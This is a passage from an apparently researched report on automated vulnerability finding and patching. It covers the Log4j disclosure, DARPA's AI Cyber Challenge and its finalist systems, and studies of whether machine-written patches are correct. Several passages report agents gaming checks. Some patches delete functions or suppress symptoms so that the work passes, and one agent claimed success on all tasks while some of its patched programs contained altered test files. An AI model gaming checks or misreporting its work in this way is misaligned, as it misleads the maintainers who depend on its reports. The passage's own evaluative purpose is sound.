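The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, gives a timeline of the flaw's disclosure and repair in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. Apache's developers began publicly reviewing code for a fix on 29 November and added the fix to the source code on 5 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted exploit, and Apache released the repaired version the next day, earlier than it had planned.

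That was 16 days after the report. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from a test release on 6 December, but could not confirm this. The earliest known use of the flaw began on 1 December and appeared to be someone testing the Alibaba engineer's proof. The Board found no other attacks before 9 December. One company saw a surge in scanning within two hours of the flaw becoming public, and five days later the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

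Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j. Apache disclosed them on 14, 18 and 28 December and fixed them in further releases, so administrators who had updated promptly had to update again.

More fuzzing might not have prevented this. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the original flaw, though a thorough review by people might have. Exploiting the flaw did not have to crash Log4j, because it used a feature that the developers had deliberately added. About a week after the disclosure, Google announced that OSS-Fuzz could now detect this class of flaw. Google had paid the security company Code Intelligence $25,000 for work that included adapting a fuzzer to detect such lookups, which was fairly easy once people knew what to look for.

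### Why the patch spread slowly

Many products contained Log4j without their owners' knowledge. Google (2021) examined Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, and at first counted 35,863 packages that depended on the affected code, about 8 percent of the total. Less than a week after the disclosure, 13 percent of them had a fixed version. Apache then clarified that only one of two Log4j components was vulnerable, which cut the count to just over 17,000 packages. By 19 December, 25 percent of those had a fixed version.

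More than 80 percent of the packages in the first count used Log4j only indirectly, through other packages, and in most cases the chain was at least five steps long. Java developers commonly specify an exact version of each package, so a new release of Log4j does not automatically reach the programs that depend on it. If five maintainers in a chain must release updates in turn and each takes a week, the last package gets the fix after five weeks, even if Log4j's developers fixed the flaw in an hour.

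Many developers kept using old versions of Log4j even when safe ones were available. In January 2022, nearly half of all Log4j downloads were still vulnerable, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. A year after the disclosure, the share was about one in four, according to Cloud Wars. It had fallen to 13 percent by late 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that it was still 13 percent in 2025, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads.

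Sonatype sells tools for managing this risk. Its download figures also don't show how many systems run the vulnerable software, because one company's automated builds may download the same old file thousands of times. But ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports a similar figure for running software. In late 2024 the security company Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12 percent of Java applications.

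By July 2022, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It found that attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts predicted, but warned that nobody kept reliable figures. Defending against the flaw still took a lot of work. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

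### The view by 2023

By 2023 it seemed that discovery could grow with the number of computers assigned to it, while repair and deployment still depended on people. Log4Shell is strong evidence that deployment did. The evidence on repair is weaker, because developers who used OSS-Fuzz mostly kept up with the bugs they could reproduce, and those bugs arrived at a manageable rate. The 44,102 reports that Keller and colleagues studied, which include failed builds as well as bugs, average about 78 per project over nearly six years. Nobody had yet seen what a project's maintainers would do if machines sent them that many real vulnerabilities in a month.

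Google first used language models in OSS-Fuzz in 2023, to write harnesses, which led to more discoveries. In July 2026, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz would begin attaching machine-written patches to reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs. Google engineers would review the patches during the trial period.

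## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025: the rules and the competing systems

In 2023 DARPA opened a second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), this time with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source C and Java projects of the kind that hospitals, banks and utilities rely on, rather than in small programs written for the contest, as in 2016. They received the source code and could use commercial language models, and they no longer broke into each other's programs.

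Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. They include organizers and members of three competing teams, and they had access to the finalists' code and the official results database.

### From 42 entrants to seven finalists

Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants, while The Record reports that more than 90 teams began and 39 reached the August 2024 semifinal. According to DARPA (2024), every system in the semifinal received modified versions of the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the automation server Jenkins, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents.

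The organizers planted flaws in a series of changes to each project, with at most one flaw per change. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required a system to submit an input that triggered the flaw and name the change that had introduced it before it could submit a patch. Each system ran on three 64-core servers and could use only language models that the organizers had chosen.

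Together the systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 of them, and found one real bug in SQLite. The bar for reaching the final was low. According to AIxCC, every finalist had found more than one flaw, in more than one class. The seven finalists received $2 million each and had to agree to open-source their systems after the final.

Under the semifinal rules, a system that was good at patching but poor at finding flaws could hardly score, so the organizers let finalists submit patches without their own proof of the flaw. They also switched to OSS-Fuzz's standard format, because adapting the systems to each project separately had taken too much engineering.

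### The final

The final began on 26 June 2025, after three unscored practice rounds, and ran for about 143 hours. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) specified that teams would lose access to their cloud accounts when the round opened, so nobody could step in if a system failed. Submissions made after a system exceeded either budget earned no points.

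Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges, based on 24 projects and containing 63 planted flaws. The smallest project, the photo library libexif, had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them loosely on old ones, so that the language models could not just reproduce memorized answers. Systems also earned points for real flaws that nobody had planted.

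Sixteen of the challenges were full scans, in which a system had 12 hours to search an entire project, as a developer might before a release. The other 32 were delta scans, in which a system had six hours to examine one proposed change, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. A change could expose a flaw in old code, for example by altering a setting so that a faulty routine began to run.

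The contest left out two parts of the real problem, writing harnesses and showing what an attacker could do with a flaw. The organizers supplied the harnesses, which are tedious to write, and did not score the five additional challenges that lacked them. A proof of vulnerability only had to make the program crash or otherwise fail when a harness ran it, whereas in the 2016 contest a machine had to show that it could take control of a program or read its secrets.

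### How a system earned points

| Submission | Most points | Fewest points if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Verdict on a static-analysis report | 1 | 0.5 |

The organizers sent out 13 reports like those static-analysis tools produce when they scan code without running it. Eight described real flaws and five did not, and a system earned points for classifying them correctly.

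The value of a correct submission fell steadily from its maximum at the start of a challenge to half of that at the deadline. In symbols, DARPA multiplied the maximum by

*τ* = 0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time)

A system could also bundle submissions about the same flaw. Linking a proof to its patch earned a bonus of half their combined value, and correctly adding a static-analysis report earned three more points, so a bundle could earn at most seven. A wrong link made the bundle's value negative. Maintainers would save a lot of time if a report arrived with its proof and patch, but would waste time on a mismatched set.

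Finally, DARPA multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were correct. This factor forgives occasional mistakes. A system that is right 90 percent of the time loses 0.01 percent of its points, and one that is right half the time loses about 6 percent. But two correct submissions and ten wrong ones cost a system 48 percent.

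A patch had to compile, pass the project's tests and stop every known proof for the flaw, including those from the organizers and rival teams. This made it harder to score with an overfitted patch. In the earlier 96-byte buffer example, a patch that rejects only 400-byte messages would fail if any rival submitted a 150-byte proof. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that teams could hurt their rivals by submitting such proofs. Sending extra proofs of the same flaw did not reduce a system's accuracy, but it lowered its score, because only the last one earned points and its value had fallen by then.

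Other teams' proofs would not expose a patch that rejects too much, such as one that rejects every message. The organizers relied on functional tests and a review after the round to catch such patches. They also banned "Superman defenses", such as removing every instruction that frees memory to fix a program that frees the same memory twice.

### A fast wrong patch and a slow right one

Suppose two systems prove the same flaw one hour into a six-hour delta scan. Each earns 2 × (0.5 + 5/12), or 1.83 points. One submits a patch after two hours, while the other spends longer checking and submits after five. The table shows their scores for this challenge, excluding bundles.

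| Patch | Proof | Patch points | Accuracy factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, after 2 hours | 1.83 | 5.00 | 1 | 6.83 |
| Right, after 5 hours | 1.83 | 3.50 | 1 | 5.33 |
| Wrong, after 2 hours | 1.83 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.72 |
| Wrong after 2 hours, replaced by a right one after 5 | 1.83 | 3.50 | 0.99 | 5.27 |

Three extra hours of checking lower the score by 1.5 points, while a wrong patch lowers it by more than five. If the slow patch is certain to be right and the fast one is final, submitting early scores better only when the fast patch has at least a 71 percent chance of being right. Bundling would make the choice matter more, since the slow system would gain another 2.67 points.

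Nearly all of the loss comes from the patch earning no points, and very little comes from the accuracy factor. As the last row shows, a system that detected its mistake and submitted a better patch would lose almost nothing. Detecting the mistake was the difficult part, because the organizers tested patches against other teams' proofs only after the deadline and a system had to find the weakness itself.

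### One flaw's path through Atlantis

The winning system, Atlantis, came from Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

Suppose a challenge contains an overflow like the one in FreeBSD, where a message field longer than 96 bytes runs past the end of a buffer. Atlantis starts a separate manager program for each challenge, so a failure in one doesn't stop work on the others. The manager builds several versions of the software, because fuzzers need different builds, and gives each part of the system a share of the budget. Team Atlanta planned on about 3,000 processor cores for a delta scan and 1,500 for a full scan. It reserved a quarter of its model credits for patching and 1 percent for judging static-analysis reports, and divided the rest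 among the parts that look for flaws.

Several fuzzers then run in parallel, since each works better on some programs than on others. They make little progress at first because the program rejects almost any random string of bytes as an invalid message. Meanwhile, a language model reads the harness and the code it calls and writes a script that produces valid messages, which Atlantis gives to the fuzzers. Atlantis collects the inputs from every source, keeps those that reach new code and passes them back to all the fuzzers. A fuzzer then only has to lengthen one field of a valid message, and a field of 150 bytes triggers the sanitizer.

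If a fuzzer reaches the copying routine but cannot make it fail, Atlantis can also pass the fuzzer's input to an agent that specializes in triggering faults. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a code search or a debugger, reads the results and chooses its next step.

The manager runs the 150-byte message again in a copy of the organizers' environment to confirm the crash. In a delta scan, it also checks that the message does not crash the pre-change version of the program. It then compares the list of functions active at the crash with the lists from earlier crashes. If the crash looks new, the manager submits the proof at once and requests a patch.

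According to *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the patching system then tests the message on the patched versions it has already made. If one of them no longer crashes, its patch probably already fixes the flaw, and no new one is needed. Otherwise, several workers handle the crash in parallel, each trying one agent after another until one succeeds.

Atlantis had eight patching agents, including two free coding agents from outside the team, Aider and SWE-agent. Another of the eight, Vincent, first looks for the root cause. The sanitizer points to the instruction that copies the field, but the root cause is that nothing checks the field's length first. Vincent then works out how the surrounding code is supposed to behave before writing a patch. Prism, also one of the eight, passes the problem in a loop among agents that analyze, patch and evaluate.

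Atlantis compiles each candidate patch, runs the 150-byte message again and runs the project's tests. It accepts the first patch that passes, which favors speed but makes the order of the agents matter. During development, the team noticed that some agents quickly wrote patches that deleted a function or made it stop early, which prevented the crash without repairing the program, so it put the agents most likely to write correct patches first. Workers running at the same time used models from different companies, so that one company's usage limits would not hold up all of them.

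Before submitting the patch, Atlantis tests it on other proofs it has collected. The manager then bundles the patch with the proof and any matching static-analysis report. A later patch replaces the earlier one if it stops both the new crash and the old ones. Kim and colleagues warn that this can produce one sprawling patch for several separate flaws.

The team later measured how much its variety of agents had helped. It gave five of them the proofs for 92 planted flaws, with five attempts at each. The best single agents produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 84 flaws, and all five together did so for 87. The variety therefore helped only slightly, at least when each agent had several attempts. Reliability is a better reason to use several agents, because one can break down without stopping the others.

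### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Trail of Bits, which had missed the final in 2016, built Buttercup around a fixed workflow. Its engineers divided the job into small steps in advance and used conventional tools where these worked well and language models for the rest. Four agents handle each patch in a set order. The first looks for the root cause, the second chooses a strategy, the third writes the patch, and the fourth studies any failure and suggests a correction.

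The company avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models were good enough for well-defined steps. Buttercup's most-used models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, according to slides from AIxCC. Atlantis relied most on o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3.

RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, gives its agents much more freedom. Language models and static-analysis tools first list suspected bugs. RoboDuck then filters out weak suspicions using a check that uses little compute: how much probability a model assigns to its own answer. One agent tries to find an input that reaches the suspicious code, and another tries to make that code fail. RoboDuck uses the same list to write patches, assess static-analysis reports and assemble bundles.

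Because RoboDuck starts from suspected flaws, it can patch one that it cannot trigger. Buttercup never attempts such patches. Without a proof, however, RoboDuck cannot check that the patch stops anything, or even that the flaw exists. Theori limited the risk by making the system wait at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch, and by taking into account how well its proof-based patches had done.

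The other four finalists fell at various points between these approaches. The table draws on Zhang and colleagues and, for FuzzingBrain, on *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

| System and team | Finding flaws | Patching them |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain) | Ten strategies based on language models, alongside one standard fuzzer | Thirteen strategies; after half the time, it tries patches without a proof |
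| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | The widest range of techniques, in a system of 53 components | Two kinds of patcher; it fuzzes the patched program for five minutes and waits at least an hour to choose the best set |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | Mainly fuzzing; models help with starting inputs | One agent, run with 16 combinations of settings |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | Fuzzing; tools and models also vote on suspected bugs | One agent that tries cheap models before expensive ones |

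FuzzingBrain connects its models and fuzzers simply, through a shared folder. When a model writes an input that fails to crash the program, the system saves it there. Such inputs are often nearly right, so a small random change by the fuzzer may be enough to cause a crash. The system deletes them after ten minutes to keep the folder from overflowing.

### What language models added

Language models helped most with inputs that random changes rarely produce. Some planted flaws could be reached only through complicated formats, such as PDF files with embedded forms, Excel spreadsheets, or network messages in which each item begins with its type and length. A model can read the rules of these formats in the source code, while a fuzzer has to find them by chance. All the teams that used models to create starting inputs had them write Python scripts instead of the inputs themselves. A script can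 calculate a length or checksum exactly and generate many variations.

Models could also work out how to satisfy conditions in the code, which in the contest included text patterns, arithmetic tests and several kinds of encoding. For example, if a fuzzer changes one byte of a compressed file, the program will usually fail to unpack it and stop. A model can recognize that the program unpacks its input, write the dangerous content in plain form and have the script compress it. Symbolic execution can also solve some of these conditions, but a long unpacking routine would give it too many paths to follow.

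The third contribution was assessing code changes. In a delta scan, a model could read the changed lines, suggest what might go wrong and write an input to test that part of the code. This worked even where the program chooses which function to call only at run time, which makes the path to the flaw hard to trace.

Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer without language models on the contest's planted flaws. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness, and repeated the test three times. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have stricter formats. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in delta scans.

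The researchers credit language models with most of this gain. The evidence is fairly strong but indirect, because they did not test the systems with the models switched off. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain added little except language models to ordinary fuzzing, and each found several of the 22. Atlantis and BugBuster also had fuzzers that steer toward chosen parts of a program, which is an older way to focus on changed code. But every delta-scan flaw that either of them found was also found by at least one system without such fuzzers.

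Much of the bug finding in C code still relied on fuzzing, and Team Atlanta concluded that traditional program analysis was still worth keeping. It also found that even the best existing tools needed a lot of engineering before they could handle software of this size. Both fuzzing and the models failed on some flaws. Two of these, in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, required an input that had gone through several steps of encryption or encoding. The fuzzer could not guess such an input, and the models made small errors at each step that added up to a wrong result.

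## What the AI Cyber Challenge results show

Together, the seven finalist systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (8 August 2025) reported these figures and the prizes of $4 million for Team Atlanta, $3 million for Trail of Bits and $1.5 million for Theori.

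### Reading the headline figures

Two sets of success rates are in circulation. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, program manager Andrew Carney reported at the award ceremony that the systems had found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent. Those rates were based on 70 planted flaws, but the contest's administrator later concluded that there had been only 63, and DARPA corrected the rates to 86 and 68 percent. The 68 percent is a share of all 63 flaws, although the corrected announcement describes it as a share of the flaws "identified". The systems patched 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found.

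| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Most of the improvement since the semifinal came from finding more flaws. The discovery rate more than doubled, while the share of discovered flaws that the systems patched rose from 68 to 80 percent. This comparison is rough because the two rounds used different projects, budgets and rules.

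Counts of the real, unplanted flaws also differ. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who worked later from the contest's full database, count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. DARPA's figure was probably preliminary, since according to Carney's slides, more information would follow once the maintainers had dealt with the reports. In DARPA's count, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and none of the six flaws in C had one. Maintainers had found and fixed one of those six themselves at about the same time.

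The $152 is the average cost per success, which Carney defines as any accepted proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so it is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000, which at $152 each would pay for roughly 2,360 successes. The accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 correct submissions, not counting duplicates. DARPA's average therefore probably includes many duplicates, such as the more than 1,200 proofs that Lacrosse sent for a single flaw. Atlantis spent about $3,300 per correct patch and RoboDuck about $1,600, including the cost of finding the flaws. Both amounts are far below the largest rewards that companies pay for a reported flaw, which DARPA puts at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

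### Why Atlantis won

The next table uses the scores, spending and accuracy rates from Zhang and colleagues. It leaves out duplicate patches.

| System | Final score | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 31 | 6 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 19 | 5 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 20 | 43 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 14 | 46 | $75,400 |
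| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 11 | 0 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 3 | 1 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 2 | $7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early but stalled after the third and fourth phases. The most likely cause of the stalls is a challenge based on Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes of disk space each, or about a terabyte in total. The researchers cannot be certain because the teams uploaded only part of their logs.

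Other systems failed in more ordinary ways. Lacrosse's scheduler ran out of memory early and never recovered. BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis, but it lost most of those points to a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Shellphish set its model budget wrongly. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, a library for reading Office files. It also failed to patch three flaws in systemd, a core component of Linux. Kim and colleagues traced this to a broken link among systemd's files, which stopped the patching system from starting.

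RoboDuck lost second place because of its wrong submissions. It had more points than Buttercup before the accuracy penalty, which deducted 16.3 points and left it 8.7 behind. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, as did FuzzingBrain's.

Ordinary tools could handle much of the contest. Fuzzing without a language model triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and two general patching agents, when given a proof of each flaw, correctly fixed 31 and 33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. They did not build one, and they tested in a laboratory, without the scheduling and storage problems that hurt the finalists. But the scores make their conclusion plausible. At Atlantis's speed, finding, patching and bundling a flaw earned about 11 points, so doing this for about 20 flaws would have been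 enough to overtake RoboDuck.

The finalists' extra engineering let them fix, between them, 16 planted flaws that neither general agent could. But the ranking mostly reflects how hard it is to keep a large automatic system running for six days on software it has never seen. For example, one planted flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but systems that ran it only once discarded valid proofs.

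### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

The organizers reviewed patches by hand after the final, so the count of 43 patched flaws relies on human review as well as automatic tests. A system working on its own has no such review. To test how much the review matters, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the two general agents the organizers' proofs for all 63 planted flaws. They kept patches that compiled, stopped the proof from working and passed the project's tests. Two experts then examined the patches they kept.

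Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, produced passing patches for 53 flaws, and the experts rejected 20 of them (38 percent). MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Atlantis, produced passing patches for 57, and the experts rejected 26 (46 percent). MultiRetrieval therefore ranked higher on the automatic checks even though it fixed fewer flaws, 31 compared with Claude Code's 33.

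Atlantis and Buttercup, the most accurate of the finalists that submitted many patches, did better. About 16 percent of Atlantis's patches and 21 percent of Buttercup's were wrong. These rates are not strictly comparable with the agents', because the finalists chose which patches to submit and the organizers also tested those patches against rival teams' proofs. Artiphishell submitted only 11 patches, and all were correct. Fuzzing each patched program may have helped, but the flaws Artiphishell fixed may also have been easier.

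Atlantis's 16 percent combines very different results for planted and unplanted flaws. Kim and colleagues examined all 42 patches that the system submitted, including some that the official count treats as duplicates. Only one of the 28 patches for planted flaws was wrong, compared with ten of the 14 for unplanted flaws. Some of the unplanted flaws were already in the original software, while the organizers had accidentally introduced others while planting flaws. The team attributes the difference to the organizers having written functional tests with only the planted flaws in mind. Fourteen patches are a small sample, but a newly discovered flaw in a real project is more like the unplanted flaws than the planted ones.

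In one kind of error, an agent may suppress the symptom. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of patching agents, includes an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and the interpreter runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list, which the interpreter then reads. One type of assignment adds two arguments to the call later, so packing should start at 13, but a wrong number in one check made it start at 14. A call with 13 arguments therefore reached the interpreter with 15 unpacked arguments, and the interpreter treated the first one as a list and read memory that it should not have accessed.

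The developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the interpreter, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments have no such check and can still fail in the same way. If the first argument happens to be itself a list, the check passes, and the interpreter unpacks that list as if it held all the arguments. The program then continues with the wrong data and gives no sign of an error.

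A fix may also be incomplete. One flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, let an XML document make the program open other files. Agents tightened the XML settings but missed a critical one. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a similar failure on a planted variant of the Log4j flaw. Many agents limited lookups to a list of approved protocols, but the right fix was to turn lookups off.

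Other patches remove the flaw but change what the program does. One patch for libavif, which decodes images, stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong color because it mishandled the neighboring pixels their color depends on. A patch for Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, rewrote the links inside an archive when it only needed to check that they were safe. The existing tests covered neither case.

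Finally, a patch can introduce a new bug. One agent patched a memory misuse bug in systemd by deleting the instruction that freed the memory, which caused a memory leak.

Team Atlanta sorted 145 wrong patches from newer agents by type of fault, placing some in more than one group. Changed or broken behavior was the most common fault, with 55 cases, followed by suppressed symptoms with 38 and inadequate checks with 28. More fuzzing might expose many of the suppressed symptoms and inadequate checks, but it would miss most of the behavior faults, which often cause no crash.

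### Newer agents

The agents in that early 2026 study were ordinary programming tools with default settings. Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of tool and model on the same 63 planted flaws and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combination fixed about 45 flaws correctly, slightly more than all seven finalists managed together, although the finalists had to find the flaws first. The 2025 version of Claude Code fixed 33, but it had three runs at each flaw and the newer agents had one, so progress may have been a little faster than the rise from 33 to 45. About 20 percent of the best agents' passing patches were still wrong, as were about 40 percent of the weakest agent's.

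Team Atlanta also had a model choose among patches from several agents. With three agents, the result was usually at least as good as the best single agent's, and adding more agents did not reliably help. A correct patch seems easier to recognize when compared with a clumsy one.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether specialized designs like the finalists' were still worth building. It compares a fixed workflow, a single agent, a team of agents and Claude Code on 19 Java flaws. Claude Code fixed 16, and the best specialized design fixed 13. Claude Code typically took around ten minutes, but it used more tokens than the others on most tasks. It also reported success on all 19, although three of its patched programs failed functional tests or contained altered test files. The researchers judged patches only by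 replaying the crash and running tests, so a manual review would probably have lowered all these scores.

The most demanding test so far is PatchBench, which gave 213 tasks to 11 agents, including the patching agents of the top three finalists. Shen and colleagues had found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models remembered them. They therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code. They also tested each patch with several inputs that crash the unpatched program, and compared the program's results on harmless inputs with those of a correctly patched copy.

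The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97 percent of tasks. Their success rates fell to between 75 and 82 percent when their patches were tested on additional crashing inputs, and to about half when the patched program also had to behave correctly. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and letting the agents spend more did not help beyond a certain point.

PatchBench is deliberately hard. It includes only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, as in the mruby case. Such flaws made up 92 of the 300 in the older benchmark, so a success rate of one half applies to perhaps a third of flaws. The system presented in *Prism* (2026), which uses several teams of agents, also did worse on such flaws. It fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, including 13 of the 21 whose fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report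 (62 percent) and 64 of the other 71 (90 percent).

### What a 45-minute patch is worth

DARPA probably did not measure its 45-minute average from when a system received the software. Correct patches earned an average of about 5.4 out of 6 points, which corresponds to submitting them a fifth of the way through a challenge, or 72 minutes into a six-hour challenge and later in a 12-hour one. DARPA may instead have measured from the discovery of the flaw, or it may have included incorrect patches that were submitted quickly.

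In either case, having a person check the patch adds a good deal of time. Zhang and colleagues spent a person-week reviewing each general agent's patches. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 38 minutes for each of the 63 flaws, about as long as a finalist needed to write a patch. These reviewers were security experts and had the organizers' data on every flaw. Their time cost far more than the model fees for Claude Code's patches, which were under $2 per flaw.

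A maintainer who can spend five hours a week reviewing patches, at 38 minutes each, can get through about eight. A system that writes a patch every 45 minutes around the clock produces 224 in the same week. Doubling the system's speed would not increase the number of patches approved, but providing better evidence with each patch might, if it shortened the review.

The alternative is to install patches without review. With the best agents of early 2026, about one in five patches that passed the automatic checks would be wrong. Mechanical Phish withdrew a similar share of its patches in 2016, but it could do so within minutes because the organizers measured every program in each round. Once a patch has passed all of a project's tests, the project has no similar measurement to show that the patch is wrong.

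*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch which blocks the test input but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. This is persuasive for a project's official code, where such a patch would close the report and end the search for a real fix, but it is too strong as a general rule. A company under attack might sensibly accept a clumsy patch that blocks the exploit in use while someone writes a better one.

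The AI Cyber Challenge cannot show how that trade would work out, because it had no attackers. No rival tried to break into a patched program, as rivals did in 2016. Nobody tried to write an exploit before the patch was ready, so the contest does not show whether 45 minutes is fast enough. Nobody installed the patches on a system in use, either. The contest timed only the discovery of a flaw and the creation of a patch, two of the five moments that determine how long a system is exposed.

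Maintainers were also absent, with one partial exception. Atlantis found a real flaw in PDFBox, where a malformed file could make the program follow a document's page structure in an endless loop. Atlantis's patch made the program record the points it had already visited. While the judges were still evaluating the final, someone suggested the same change, apart from one blank line, to PDFBox's maintainers, who accepted it. Kim and colleagues do not know whether the suggestion came from their system, but the acceptance shows that at least one machine-written patch met a real project's standard.

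### The systems after the contest

Four teams released their systems as open source on the day of the announcement, and the other three followed. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes to encourage use of the systems. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, teams would receive this money only after showing that they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects.

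More than six months later, hardly anyone outside the original teams could use the systems. Chin and colleagues examined all seven and found that each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each team had also built its own software for tracking model spending and testing patches, and its methods relied so heavily on that software that nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher. About half the teams later published versions or instructions for running their systems on a single machine.

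Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS to solve this problem. It is a free framework that runs parts of different systems on an ordinary computer, lets them exchange proofs and patches, and cuts off any part that exceeds its budget. It accepts any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz, but someone still has to write a harness for other software. The team moved Atlantis's three bug-finding systems into the framework, taking between one and about four working days for each. They dropped some components, including a form of symbolic execution that had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results in the final.

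They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects, giving each 16 processor cores, 24 hours and up to $50 of model credits. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. Model fees were at most $40 per bug, so a small team could afford to search this way.

A model also wrote a patch for each bug, and the framework checked that the patch stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The researchers reviewed every patch themselves before sending it to the maintainers. When the results came out in early 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet replied about the other six.

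## The first language-model bug hunters, 2024 to early 2026

While teams were still building systems for the AI Cyber Challenge, AI companies began using general language models to look for flaws in software already in use. Nobody had planted flaws in this software, so the companies could count the flaws their models found but not the ones they missed. Someone also had to decide whether each finding was real. Most figures from these years come from the companies that built the systems, and the figures are more credible where an outsider checked the findings.

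### The working loop

A language model looking for flaws works in a loop. It reads part of the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and tests it, often by running the program on an input in a debugger. If nothing happens, the model revises the hypothesis or drops it. If the program crashes in a way that breaks its security, the input is a proof of vulnerability.

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google's Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind. In early October 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs. Google Project Zero (2024) believes this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Google published long excerpts from the run.

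To narrow the agent's search, the researchers collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain in the code. They took this approach because attackers often exploit flaws similar to ones that developers have already fixed. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

In the successful run, the change dealt with search conditions on virtual tables, whose rows come from program code instead of storage. The agent suspected that SQLite mishandled some of these conditions. It first adapted a test that came with the change, but its copy of SQLite lacked an extension that the test needed. The agent then searched the source code for virtual tables that its copy did have, chose one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote queries for it until the program crashed. The bug it hit was slightly different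 from the one it had suspected. This query is enough to trigger it:

```
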